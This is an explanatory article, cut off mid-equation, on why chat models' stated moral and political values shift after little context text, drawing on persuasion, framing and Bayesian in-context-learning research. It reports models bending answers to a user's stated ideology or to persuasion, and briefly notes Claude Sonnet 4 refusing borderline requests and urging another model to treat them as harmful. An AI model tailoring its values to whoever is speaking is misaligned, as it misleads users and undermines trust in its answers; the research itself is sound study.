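# In-context persona inference as an explanation for rapid value shifts in chat models

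## Chat models, stated values and Bayes' rule

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model trained further to answer users in dialogue. Its answers to questions about morals or politics can change after it reads a small amount of text. In-context persona inference is one explanation for these changes.

In a hypothetical example, someone asks a chat model whether it is all right to break a promise that has become a burden to keep. The model replies that it depends on who would lose out, and how badly. The next day, in a new conversation, the same person first writes that they grew up above their grandfather's hardware shop, that he did business on a handshake and never went back on one, and that the model's way of talking reminds them of him. They then ask the same question in the same words, and this time the model says no, a promise must be kept however great the burden.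 The added sentences give no argument for keeping promises; they only describe a man who might have given the second answer.

### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives an example with a three-word vocabulary. The text so far is "The dog chased", and the model's scores for "cat", "ball" and "car" are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The software picks one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A 300-word reply takes several hundred repetitions.

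The numbers inside the model that turn text into scores are its weights, and two stages of training set them. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text (1 to 20 trillion tokens, by Krishnamurthy's figures) and adjusts the weights to make the token that really came next more probable. In symbols, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

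where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. Nothing in this formula mentions values or helpfulness. It does reward modelling people, though. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a long post from the AI developer Anthropic, use a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue that story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. The same goes for every novel, speech and forum quarrel in the training text.

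Post-training starts from that predictor. Developers format text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and adjust the weights so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what they want. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank alternative replies and a second model learns to predict their rankings. Training then pushes the chat model towards replies with a high predicted rank, with a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model. Krishnamurthy estimates that post-training uses 100 million to 10 billion tokens, a small fraction of what pretraining uses. That fraction may be changing, since Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter companion to the post by Marks and colleagues, reports that the scale of post-training grew substantially during 2025.

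A pretrained model can act as a rudimentary assistant without post-training. Marks and colleagues describe 2021 work in which Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations, all with a helpful Assistant, before the user's request and let the pretrained model continue the text. The model's weights stayed the same, but the sample conversations made a helpful reply the most probable continuation.

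Those fourteen conversations were part of the model's context, which is all the text it can read when it produces its next words. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists what the context includes: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), every user message, documents, the results of tools such as web search, and the model's own replies, which become input for the next turn. The largest Claude contexts hold a million tokens. The model receives all of this as one sequence. Markers show who is speaking in each turn, and post-training teaches the model to respond to them, but they are also tokens in that sequence.

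A chat model uses its weights to produce a reply but doesn't change them. Changing them takes a separate computation, which compares the model's output with a target or a reward and calculates how to adjust each weight. Providers run that computation centrally, every few weeks or months according to Krishnamurthy, rather than after each conversation. *Memento-Skills* (2026) concludes that when a model's weights are frozen, "all adaptation must come from the input". Researchers call such adaptation in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, tested it by placing examples of a task in the context, typically 10 to 100, without updating the weights.

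Context alone can greatly change how a model performs. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, streams of related tasks, such as repairs to one code repository. Keeping records of earlier attempts in the context raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, and updating the weights as well added only about two points more. A conversation could have a lasting effect on the model in research systems like this that update weights during deployment, but not in an ordinary chat product. If the same model gave both answers about promises, only the text in its context or random sampling can explain the difference.

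### What counts as a value shift

A stated value is a moral, political or personal commitment that a model expresses when someone asks. A value shift is a change in the model's answers to the same value questions after text has entered its context. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, give the definition a form that carries over directly from beliefs to values:

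$$p(y \mid x, \varnothing) \;\to\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $\varnothing$ an empty context and $c$ the accumulated one. The probabilities matter because random sampling can produce two different answers with no shift, so one changed answer, as in the illustration, would prove very little. A model that answers "it depends" in 70 of 100 conversations without the grandfather and in 20 of 100 with him has shifted.

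The question also has to stay fixed, because its format can affect the result about as much as any other factor. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models in two ways, once from abstract comparisons ("which matters more?") and once from the model's choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. When both formats forced a choice between two options, the two rankings for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B correlated at about 0.2. When the abstract questions also allowed "equal preference" and "depends", the correlation rose to about 0.7. So some of the values that forced choices record are closer to indifference, and those are presumably easy to shift.

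That experiment relies on a distinction between what a model endorses and what it does. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) takes its terms for this distinction from economics, where stated preferences are what people report and revealed preferences are what their choices show. A model might argue for veganism and then pick a steakhouse when a user asks it to book dinner. Stated and revealed preferences can also change by different amounts. Geng and colleagues found that after debates with another model, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% of its stated positions but 40.0% of its actions, while GPT-5's stated positions changed more than its actions did. Stating values in the context does not reliably govern choices either. When Mahajan and colleagues put a model's own stated ranking in its system prompt, its choices often matched the ranking less well, and for the Claude models this happened consistently.

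Geng and colleagues set aside the question of what the model represents internally, pointing out that people, too, report beliefs they don't hold, for instance because another answer would look better. A model's answer may change because its internal state has changed, or because it now reports the same state differently. Telling which happened requires measuring the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it reads, as well as looking at its answers.

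The last term, persona, means a character the model can simulate, with traits, beliefs and values that tend to occur together. The default persona is the assistant character that a chat model shows when nothing in the context suggests another. A persona is distinct from the model that simulates it. Anthropic compares personas to Hamlet, whose goals and beliefs people can sensibly discuss although he isn't real. If this view of chat models is right, then "the model changed its values" is imprecise, and a somewhat different character answered in the second conversation about promises.

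### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should move the probability of a hypothesis. Take two hypotheses about who is answering in that second conversation. Under $H_1$ it is a character like the grandfather, and under $H_0$ it is the default assistant. The evidence $e$ is the three added sentences. The probability of a hypothesis before the evidence is its prior, and the probability afterwards is its posterior. The likelihood of the evidence is how probable that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, a comparison of two hypotheses doesn't depend on the individual likelihoods, only on their ratio:

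$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid e)}{P(H_0 \mid e)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)} \times \frac{P(e \mid H_1)}{P(e \mid H_0)}$$

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Suppose the prior odds on the grandfather-like character are 1 to 99, and the three sentences are 20 times more probable in a conversation with such a character than in one with the default assistant. The posterior odds are then 20 to 99, so the character's probability has risen from 1% to about 17%.

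That is a big change, but the default assistant is still more likely. Strong evidence for an improbable hypothesis often leaves it improbable. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, gives a medical example. A positive screening test favours HIV infection by 500 to 1, but only about 1 in 100,000 of the blood donors in the example carry the virus, so a donor who tests positive still has less than a 1 in 100 chance of having it.

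Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above. In the example, the prior log odds are −4.60, the evidence adds 3.00, and the posterior log odds are −1.60. Suppose the user adds a second passage that is equally strong evidence and independent of the first. It adds another 3.00, bringing the total to +1.40, or odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of the grandfather. The first passage raised the probability by 16 percentage points and the second by 63, although both added the same amount to the log odds.

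Likelihood ratios multiply, and their logarithms add, only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis, meaning that one piece doesn't change the probability of the others. Sentences in a conversation rarely meet that condition. Once the user has said that the grandfather did business on a handshake, adding that he kept his word provides little new evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models how a language model's log odds between a persona and its alternative change with the length of the context. It includes a discount for a related reason, because measured learning curves flatten and each further example counts for less than it would under simple addition.

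No finite amount of evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero, because its log odds are minus infinity. But if post-training has only made a persona very improbable, enough text can still make it probable.

### The explanation and what it has to answer

According to the in-context persona inference explanation, a chat model has learned to predict many characters and treats the text in its context as evidence about which of them is speaking in its replies. When that evidence favours a character other than the default persona strongly enough, the model answers value questions as that character would, with no change to its weights.

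"Treats as evidence" means only that the model's output probabilities change roughly as Bayes' rule would have them change, whether or not anything in the model resembles deliberation. This claim is hard to test directly because nobody knows a pretrained model's prior over personas. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), which treats the persona as a hidden task and the statements in the context as samples from it, runs into this problem. The 1 to 99 prior above was made up. For a real model, researchers have to estimate the prior from the same behaviour they want to explain, which makes it somewhat easier for the theory to fit any result.

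*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) nevertheless reports suggestive evidence. It measures surprise, meaning how low a probability a model gives each token, on text written in the voice of a particular role. When the prompt names the role, surprise is low from the first word. With an ordinary prompt, it starts much higher and falls towards the same level over several dozen tokens, as would happen if the model initially gave the Assistant a high probability and gradually revised it. The paper calls this interpretation speculative, and a model that was only picking up the passage's vocabulary would presumably show a falling curve too. Marks and colleagues, who argue for the wider picture of chat models as simulated characters, are also unsure how complete that picture is.

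A useful version of the explanation has to answer four questions:

- Why does so little text suffice, when developers devote a whole stage of training to the default persona?
- Does the shift last? With frozen weights, a new conversation should start from the old prior. Within a conversation, however, the added text stays where it is, and the model's own altered replies join it as further evidence.
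- Can a user undo the shift with text that points the other way, as the addition of log odds suggests, or does the first impression stick?
- What would prevent it, given that a model which ignored its context could not hold a conversation at all?

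## How far stated values move within a conversation

Explaining value shifts requires knowing how large they are and how much text produces them. Researchers have used anything from one substituted phrase to a whole book, and the results vary widely.

In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) had 21 language models hold short chats about grammar, chess, history, a poem or a joke. After each one, the model answered a standard psychology questionnaire that scores ten values, such as tradition, benevolence and power. The chats had nothing to do with values, so a model with stable values should rank the ten in much the same order each time. If the order never changed, the correlation between rankings would be 1. The most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, reached 0.84. The largest Llama 2 model reached 0.47 with chat tuning and 0.17 without it. Every model with instruction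 or chat tuning was more stable than its untuned version, as one would expect if post-training establishes a default persona.

Values were less stable when the models played assigned characters. Kovač and colleagues told the models to play figures from Tolkien's books and checked whether each character, such as Gandalf, kept the same rank among the others on each value. The highest correlation was only 0.43, and stability fell as the conversations grew longer. Random variation in the answers also lowers all of these correlations, so the effect of the chats is smaller than these figures suggest, by an unknown amount.

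### Debates, persuasion and books

Geng and colleagues tested newer models on much longer contexts. They asked a model the same questions before and after a task that filled its context with text. In two of the four tasks, another model tried to change its position. In the debate task, two models from different developers took opposite sides and could argue however they liked. In the persuasion task, one model tried to persuade the other for ten rounds using a single assigned technique: facts, appeals to values, social norms, empathy or the endorsement of respected people. In the other two tasks, the model worked alone, either reading and summarising a long political text or researching that text on the web.

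The questions for debate and persuasion were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 borderline requests that one model accepted and another refused. In one dilemma, street artists have a permit to assemble but none for amplified sound, and officials must decide whether to allow the show.

For the three measures, the model chose between two opposing statements, rated its agreement from 0 to 100, and took or described an action from which a judge model inferred its position. In one action task, the model is at a border checkpoint and must call a tool to approve or deny entry to an applicant whose documents are missing.

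The table gives the percentage of stated positions and actions that changed sides. The persuasion columns are for persuasion by facts, the technique that moved GPT-5 most. The last two models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights.

| Model | Stated, after debate | Stated, after persuasion | Actions, after debate | Actions, after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 40.6 | 43.3 |
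| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 40.0 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 23.9 | 25.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 17.8 | 19.4 |

GPT-5 changed sides on 72.7% of the questions after persuasion, but its ratings on the 0 to 100 scale moved by only 29.4 points on average. If the answers that changed sides account for all of that movement, they moved about 40 points each, for example from 30 to 70. Claude Sonnet 4's stated positions moved much less, partly because it often refused the borderline requests and then persuaded the other model to treat them as harmful. Some of GPT-5's movement may therefore have been towards caution.

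When Geng and colleagues compared persuasion lasting 2 to 10 rounds, stated positions changed early, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. The persuasion technique affected stated positions but had no statistically significant effect on actions.

For the reading task, Geng and colleagues used 51 political questions and 14 texts of up to 80,000 words, half conservative and half progressive. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions, Claude Sonnet 4 18.4% and GPT-5 13.5%. Web research had less effect (10.8% for Grok 4 and 1.7% for GPT-5), probably because research agents keep short excerpts and summaries instead of whole texts. The effect varied widely between books. Grok 4 changed 51.0% of its positions after Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*, but 13.7% after Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*. Their explanation is that the models start out fairly progressive, which leaves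 more room to move in a conservative direction.

Geng and colleagues also tested which parts of a book matter, using 30 combinations of a conservative text and a political question. When they blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to the question, Grok 4 still changed sides in 27 of the 30. The general outlook of the remaining text was apparently enough, which fits the idea that the model infers a kind of speaker. They similarly conclude that broad framing built up over the whole text drives the shift. But when they gave Grok 4 only the ten most relevant sentences, it changed sides in 23 of the 30. This is not far short of the whole book's effect, so most of the book may have been unnecessary. DeepSeek V3.1 moved little in either test.

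### Answers that change without any added text

Geng and colleagues did not ask their questions twice with no task in between, so they can't separate shifts caused by the task from random variation. Their statistical tests for the reading task compare the share of changed answers with zero, but random variation alone would produce a share above zero.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) gives a rough idea of the background rate. It repeated a set of judgments about persuasive forum posts three times. GPT-5.5 gave the same answer every time in 89.8% of cases, and any two of its runs agreed at least 92.8% of the time. A background rate of about 7% would account for only a small part of GPT-5's 72.7% after persuasion, but about half of the 13.5% after reading. GPT-5's true background rate on the political questions is probably lower, since only 1.7% of its answers changed after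 web research.

The figures for actions are harder to trust. Gemini 2.5 Pro's actions changed on 23% to 33% of the tasks, whichever of the 14 texts it had read. This rate depends so little on the text that the changes look more like instability in the model's behavior than an effect of the reading. The same doubt applies to some of the stated positions. After reading Marx's *Capital*, Grok 4 changed 27.5% of its choices between two statements, yet its average rating on the 0 to 100 scale moved by only 0.1 points. After reading Scruton, its average rating moved by 54.4 points, which is too much for random variation to plausibly explain.

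Geng and colleagues chose debate questions on which models disagreed. Such questions are more likely than most to be close calls, so both noise and persuasion should shift models' answers to them more easily than answers to a typical value question.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of eight models on 78 moral dilemmas, uses better controls. To isolate the argument's effect, it averages repeated baseline answers and runs some trials with the accompanying cue but no argument.

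### One clause, one phrase, one word

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added far less text and sampled far more often. They gave 22 models 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader because nothing else will save the hostages. They then made a small change to the description. It spelled out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned the victims into the decision-maker's family. For each version they took 60 samples, varying the question format and the order of the options, and calculated

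$$\text{shift} = p(a^* \mid v(x)) - p(a^* \mid x)$$

where $a^*$ is the rule-breaking option, $x$ the original dilemma and $v(x)$ the changed one. Most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points, and nearly all were towards breaking the rule. A model's initial preference for the rule made no difference to the size of its shift. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the same changes moved human answers by 8 to 12 points. People responded most to family ties, whereas most models responded most to consequences.

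With 60 samples per dilemma, random variation is a minor problem. However, Sauter and Schirmer did not test morally irrelevant changes, so some of the shift might occur with any edit. More fundamentally, the added words change the dilemma. Someone who would kill to save their family but not to save strangers may have had the same values all along. Different answers show a value shift only if the question stays the same, so these results are at best partial evidence of one.

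*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) came closer to holding the question fixed. It tested ten models, including several released in 2026, on ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and scored each answer on a five-point scale. One experiment changed only the politically loaded terms. One version of a question about British military aid refers to "the Ukrainian government" and "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other to "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation".

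Such substitutions moved the average answer by 0.74 points. They changed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while the rate for Claude Haiku 5.5 was at most 0.9%. When GPT-6 Luna answered in its own words, the average effect fell from 1.01 points to 0.36.

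Macmillan-Scott and colleagues ran each prompt with loaded terms five times, a control that Geng and colleagues lacked. On the multiple-choice wording questions, GPT-6 Luna's answers to an identical prompt crossed the midpoint in 4.3% of cases, and Claude Haiku 5.5's never did. The direction of the changes is even better evidence against noise, which would push answers both ways. In the free-text responses, no more than 1% of pairs changed sides in the direction opposite to the wording. The loaded terms do carry claims, though, and an invasion that really was unprovoked is a better reason for sending aid.

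Building a political assumption into the question had a larger effect, 1.14 points on average, but that result is harder to interpret. One prompt asks how immigration depresses wages, and a model that explains how may just be doing what the user asked.

The cleanest test keeps the question the same and adds a short description of the user before it. A typical description begins "I am a Black man in my 40s", then gives the user's education and the word "liberal" or "conservative". Swapping that one word produced a gap of 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education had little effect. Claude Haiku 5.5 at first refused 17.9% of these prompts, and refused more often when the user was conservative, so its figure is less certain than the others. Like the story of the grandfather's hardware shop, the description contains no argument,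 but it is about the user and doesn't say what kind of character should answer.

These are the most direct measurements on 2026 models, and they show that the effect persists, at least when reasoning is disabled in the newest ones. It is less clear whether the effect is shrinking. Sauter and Schirmer found that sensitivity had declined in newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic but increased in newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek. Claude Haiku 5.5's low reversal rates fit that pattern, but GPT-6 Luna's multiple-choice answers don't.

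Findings also differ on which political direction models move in more readily. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that prompts favouring the side that liberal users tend to take moved answers 0.74 points from a neutral baseline, while prompts favouring the other side moved them 0.23. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) likewise reports that models in multi-turn debates are more receptive to left-leaning users. In Geng and colleagues' reading experiments, however, conservative texts had the larger effect. Perhaps a short cue mostly moves a model further in the direction it already leans, while a book can overcome that lean, but nobody has compared the two using the same models and questions.

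### Sorting the shifts by amount of text

Length alone doesn't shift a model's stated values much. *PoliticsBench* (2026) took eight models through four stages of role-play in 20 scenarios and scored their politics from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). No model moved more than 8.5 points from the first stage to the last, and the average change was 0.61. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put moral questions about healthcare to 19 model configurations, either in one session or in separate ones. The largest average difference between the two formats on any question was 0.39 points. Neither study was designed to change the models' positions.

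When the context pushes in one direction, a few turns can have as much effect as many. *AMEL* (2026) placed 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier evaluations in the context, 90% of them with the same verdict, and measured how far they biased the next yes-or-no judgment. The bias did not grow with the number of evaluations. This resembles the early change in stated positions under persuasion, although the judgments were not about values.

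The table sorts the main results by the amount of added text. The results come from different models, questions and measures, so comparing rows doesn't show how the effect grows with length.

| Added text | Size of the shift | Control for random variation |
|---|---|---|
| One word or phrase | User's stated ideology: 0.61 to 1.48 points out of five. Loaded terms: 16.9% of pairs changed sides in open-weight models, 4.2% in closed ones (Macmillan-Scott and colleagues) | Repeated runs for loaded terms |
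| A clause | Mostly 5 to 15 percentage points (Sauter and Schirmer) | 60 samples per dilemma |
| Ten sentences | Grok 4 changed sides in 23 of 30 cases (Geng and colleagues) | None |
| Debate, or ten rounds of persuasion by facts | 24% to 73% of stated positions (Geng and colleagues) | None |
| Up to 80,000 words | 7% to 27% of stated positions (Geng and colleagues) | None |

A shift counts as rapid if the text that causes it would fit in a single ordinary message. Shifts caused by a word, a phrase, a clause or ten sentences are therefore rapid. Shifts that take ten rounds of persuasion are not, although the changes in stated positions within the first couple of rounds come close. The slower changes in action are not rapid either. Shifts caused by whole books count only if a short excerpt would have caused the same shift.

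## In-context learning as inference about a hidden concept

Grok 4 still changed sides after reading a book with its most relevant sentences removed, as if it had inferred the book's general outlook. There is a mathematical reason to expect such inference from any system that learns to predict text from many sources. The system infers a hidden concept, which is an unobserved property of a text, such as its topic or author, that helps predict what comes next.

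### Why a perfect predictor acts as if it inferred the source

Suppose a machine has two biased coins. One lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. For each document, the machine picks a coin at random, flips it many times and writes down the results without naming the coin. A model trained on these documents can learn that there are two coins and how often the machine uses each. But because the choice is random, the model has to use the flips in its context to infer which coin produced a new document.

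In symbols, let $c$ be the hidden concept (here, the coin), $p(c)$ the share of documents that come from it, and $p(x \mid c)$ the probability that it produces the text $x$. Adding up over concepts gives the overall probability of $x$:

$$p(x) = \sum_c p(c)\, p(x \mid c)$$

The probability that $y$ comes next is the probability of $x$ followed by $y$, divided by the probability of $x$. Splitting the numerator by concept gives

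$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)} = \sum_c p(y \mid c, x)\, \frac{p(x \mid c)\, p(c)}{p(x)}$$

By Bayes' rule, the fraction on the right is the posterior probability of the concept. So

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c, x)\, p(c \mid x)$$

Here $p(y \mid c, x)$ is the prediction of someone who knows the concept is $c$, and $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability of $c$ after reading $x$. The correct prediction is the average of $p(y \mid c, x)$ over all concepts, weighted by $p(c \mid x)$.

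In the coin example, the predicted chance of heads starts at 50%. After one head, the heads-heavy coin has a posterior probability of 80%, and the chance of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. After three heads in a row, the posterior is 98.5% and the predicted chance of heads is 79%. Each head adds 1.39 to the log odds of the heads-heavy coin.

Training pushes a model towards these probabilities. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) write any predictor's expected loss as the loss of the mixture prediction plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the mixture's and is zero only if they agree. A predictor that minimizes this loss therefore gives the same probabilities as applying Bayes' rule to the concept, however it computes them.

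### Prompts that look like no document

That argument covers text that continues a typical training document, but prompts are often nothing like one. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give the example of a prompt containing the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish". But the prompt as a whole is very improbable text, because a biography usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation and doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues asked when a model could still infer the right concept from such a prompt.

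In their setting, a hidden Markov model generates each document by moving at random between hidden states and emitting a token from each. The concept, $\theta$, sets the probabilities of moving from one state to another, such as from "name" to "nationality", and stays the same throughout the document. A prompt consists of $n$ examples of $k$ tokens each, all from a single concept $\theta^*$ and separated by a delimiter such as a line break.

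Xie and colleagues compare every rival concept $\theta$ with $\theta^*$. Apart from the ratio of their priors, the rival's posterior weight relative to that of $\theta^*$ is $\exp(n \cdot r_n(\theta))$, where

$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

This is the average log likelihood ratio per example. If it settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate.

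The unnatural joins between examples get in the way. They could happen to favour the wrong concept, and they also make the examples dependent on each other, so that their log likelihood ratios don't simply add up. Xie and colleagues deal with both problems through the delimiter. They assume that only certain hidden states can produce it, and that no concept makes it much more probable than another does. Given the concept, each example is then almost independent of the ones before it, with a bounded error at each join. The evidence inside an example grows with its length but the error doesn't. The right concept can be told apart from a rival if

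$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side is how strongly, on average, the $k$ tokens of an example favour $\theta^*$ over $\theta$. The right side bounds how far the start of an example and the delimiter can shift the inference towards $\theta$.

If every rival meets this condition, then as the number of examples goes to infinity, the model's most probable answer becomes the most probable answer under $\theta^*$, which gives the lowest possible error rate. Concepts that fail the condition are so similar to $\theta^*$ that confusing them with it adds little error, and this excess error falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$.

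The theorem assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that $\theta^*$ was among the training concepts. It holds in the limit of infinitely many examples and doesn't give a finite number that would be enough. If the concept is a persona, the theorem therefore doesn't cover some of the measured value shifts, which followed a single phrase.

### The GINC experiments

To test whether trained networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC. Each hidden state pairs one of 10 entities with one of 10 properties, as Einstein might be paired with nationality, and a fixed table maps each pair to a token. The entity rarely changes between tokens, while the property changes often, in a pattern that depends on the concept. They generated 1,000 documents from five concepts, about 10 million tokens in total. The test prompts contained 0 to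 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long.

Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, as the theory predicts. With 64 examples of 10 tokens and a vocabulary of 50, a 4-layer transformer (the type of network behind chat models) got 60.2% right, a 12-layer one 81.2% and a 16-layer one 84.7%. An older type of network, the LSTM, reached 95.8%, so the effect doesn't require a transformer. In-context learning failed when the training documents all came from one concept, and when they contained every possible transition between tokens in random order. It also failed on prompts from five concepts that were not in the training data.

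Sensitivity to the order of the examples is one of two GPT-3 quirks that GINC reproduces. Xie and colleagues put each of ten sets of four examples into all 24 possible orders, and the accuracy of the 4-layer transformer varied by 10% to 40% between orders of the same set. If the examples were independent given the concept, their order should make no difference, so this result is a problem for the simple picture, though maybe not a big one. The joins between examples differ from order to order, so even an exact predictor's accuracy could vary a little, and the 4-layer transformer had fitted its training data noticeably worse than the larger ones.

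A few examples can also be worse than none. In a version of GINC with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, the first few examples lowered accuracy, and further ones restored it. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unnatural structure causes the initial drop. That would fit the inequality above, since a short prompt introduces error at the joins between examples but provides little evidence about the concept.

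They also tried GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a test of completing passages. Accuracy was 69.8% with five short examples, 69.6% with five short examples each written twice, and 71.4% with ten different ones. This fits the expectation that repeated evidence adds nothing, but the differences are too small to support it strongly.

### Abrupt switches on coin flips

GINC's accuracy curves rise smoothly. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, found a more sudden change in large commercial models. They gave GPT-3.5 a list of coin flips that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails, and asked whether a random process or a non-random algorithm had produced it. For short lists, the model answered with high confidence that the process was random. Past a certain length, it quickly switched to answering with high confidence that it was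 non-random. The switch occurred for all nine patterns they tested, at a different length for each.

The same thing happened when the model had to continue the list. Only 3 of the 64 possible six-flip continuations fit a three-flip pattern. GPT-3.5 spread its probability over many continuations when it had little context, but with enough context, one version put nearly all of it on those three. Bigelow and colleagues point out that such jumps could be common and still go unnoticed, because the jumps occur at different points for different prompts and averaging over many prompts produces a smooth curve.

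There is some evidence against the simple explanation that a long repetitive list makes the model ignore its instructions. In a test with ten multiple-choice exam questions, each followed by a long run of alternating heads and tails, GPT-3.5 in most cases kept a high probability of answering the question, even after hundreds of tokens. The yes-or-no version of the task is also hard to explain as copying, because the answer appears nowhere in the list.

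Bigelow and colleagues conclude that the model selects the single most probable hypothesis and predicts from that alone, instead of averaging over hypotheses as the mixture formula requires. Their evidence for this is weaker, because averaging can also produce an abrupt switch. Each flip that matches the repeating pattern doubles the odds of the pattern over a fair coin, because a fair coin would match only half the time. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, the pattern's posterior is 3% after 5 matching flips, 51% after 10 and 97% after 15. The averaged prediction moves gradually in their illustration, but there the pattern has a prior of 25%. A sharp curve is therefore good evidence that two hypotheses compete, but weak evidence about whether the model averages them or picks one.

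### When trained transformers match the exact solution

For synthetic data, researchers can often calculate exactly what an ideal Bayesian would predict, and several groups have trained transformers on such data and compared the models' predictions with the exact ones. Nobody can do this calculation for GPT-3.5's training data.

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, used prompts made of input-output pairs that follow a hidden linear rule. The rules came from two families in equal numbers, and the model had to predict the next output. Its errors were almost identical to those of the exact Bayesian average over both families at every prompt length, and so was the rule implied by its answers. A model that computes this weighted average identifies the family and solves the problem at the same time, so it doesn't have to identify the family first.

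The same paper shows that the prior comes from the training data. Panwar and colleagues trained models on curves made of waves of different frequencies. After two points of a new curve, a model's predictions favored whichever frequencies, low or high, had been more common in training. With more points, the model found the right frequencies in both cases. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) likewise reports that a transformer identified the right family of tasks after a few examples, and needed more when the examples were noisier.

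Making the same mistakes as a Bayesian predictor is stronger evidence of Bayesian inference than matching it on familiar data, which any good learner might do. Feder and Urbanke tested for such shared mistakes. In one test, they trained transformers on sequences from sources that never change, then tested them on sequences whose source changed without any signal after 256 tokens. A Bayesian predictor that assumes a fixed source adapts slowly because it still counts the old evidence. The transformer's excess loss jumped and then fell along nearly the same curve as the Bayesian predictor's. In another test, they scrambled the symbols in a way that no source in the training family could produce. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian predictor's loss was still 2.299 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knew the source, and the transformer's was 2.309 bits higher.

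The match with Bayesian inference can fail on tasks that were not in training. Panwar and colleagues repeated an experiment by Raventós and colleagues, in which a model trains on a fixed list of linear rules. With up to 64 rules, the trained model behaved like a Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the rules on the list. With 4,096 or more, it behaved like one whose prior covers all possible linear rules, so it could handle new ones. Models trained on numbers of rules between these matched neither predictor, and they first learned to handle new rules and then lost the ability as training went on.

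Behaving as if all rules were possible is a departure from Bayes if the training data define the prior, because the data contained only the rules on the list. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, treat it as a choice between two Bayesian predictors, a memorising one with the narrow prior and a generalising one with the broad prior. They model a transformer's output as a weighted average of the two. The log odds on the memorising predictor are

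$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta}$$

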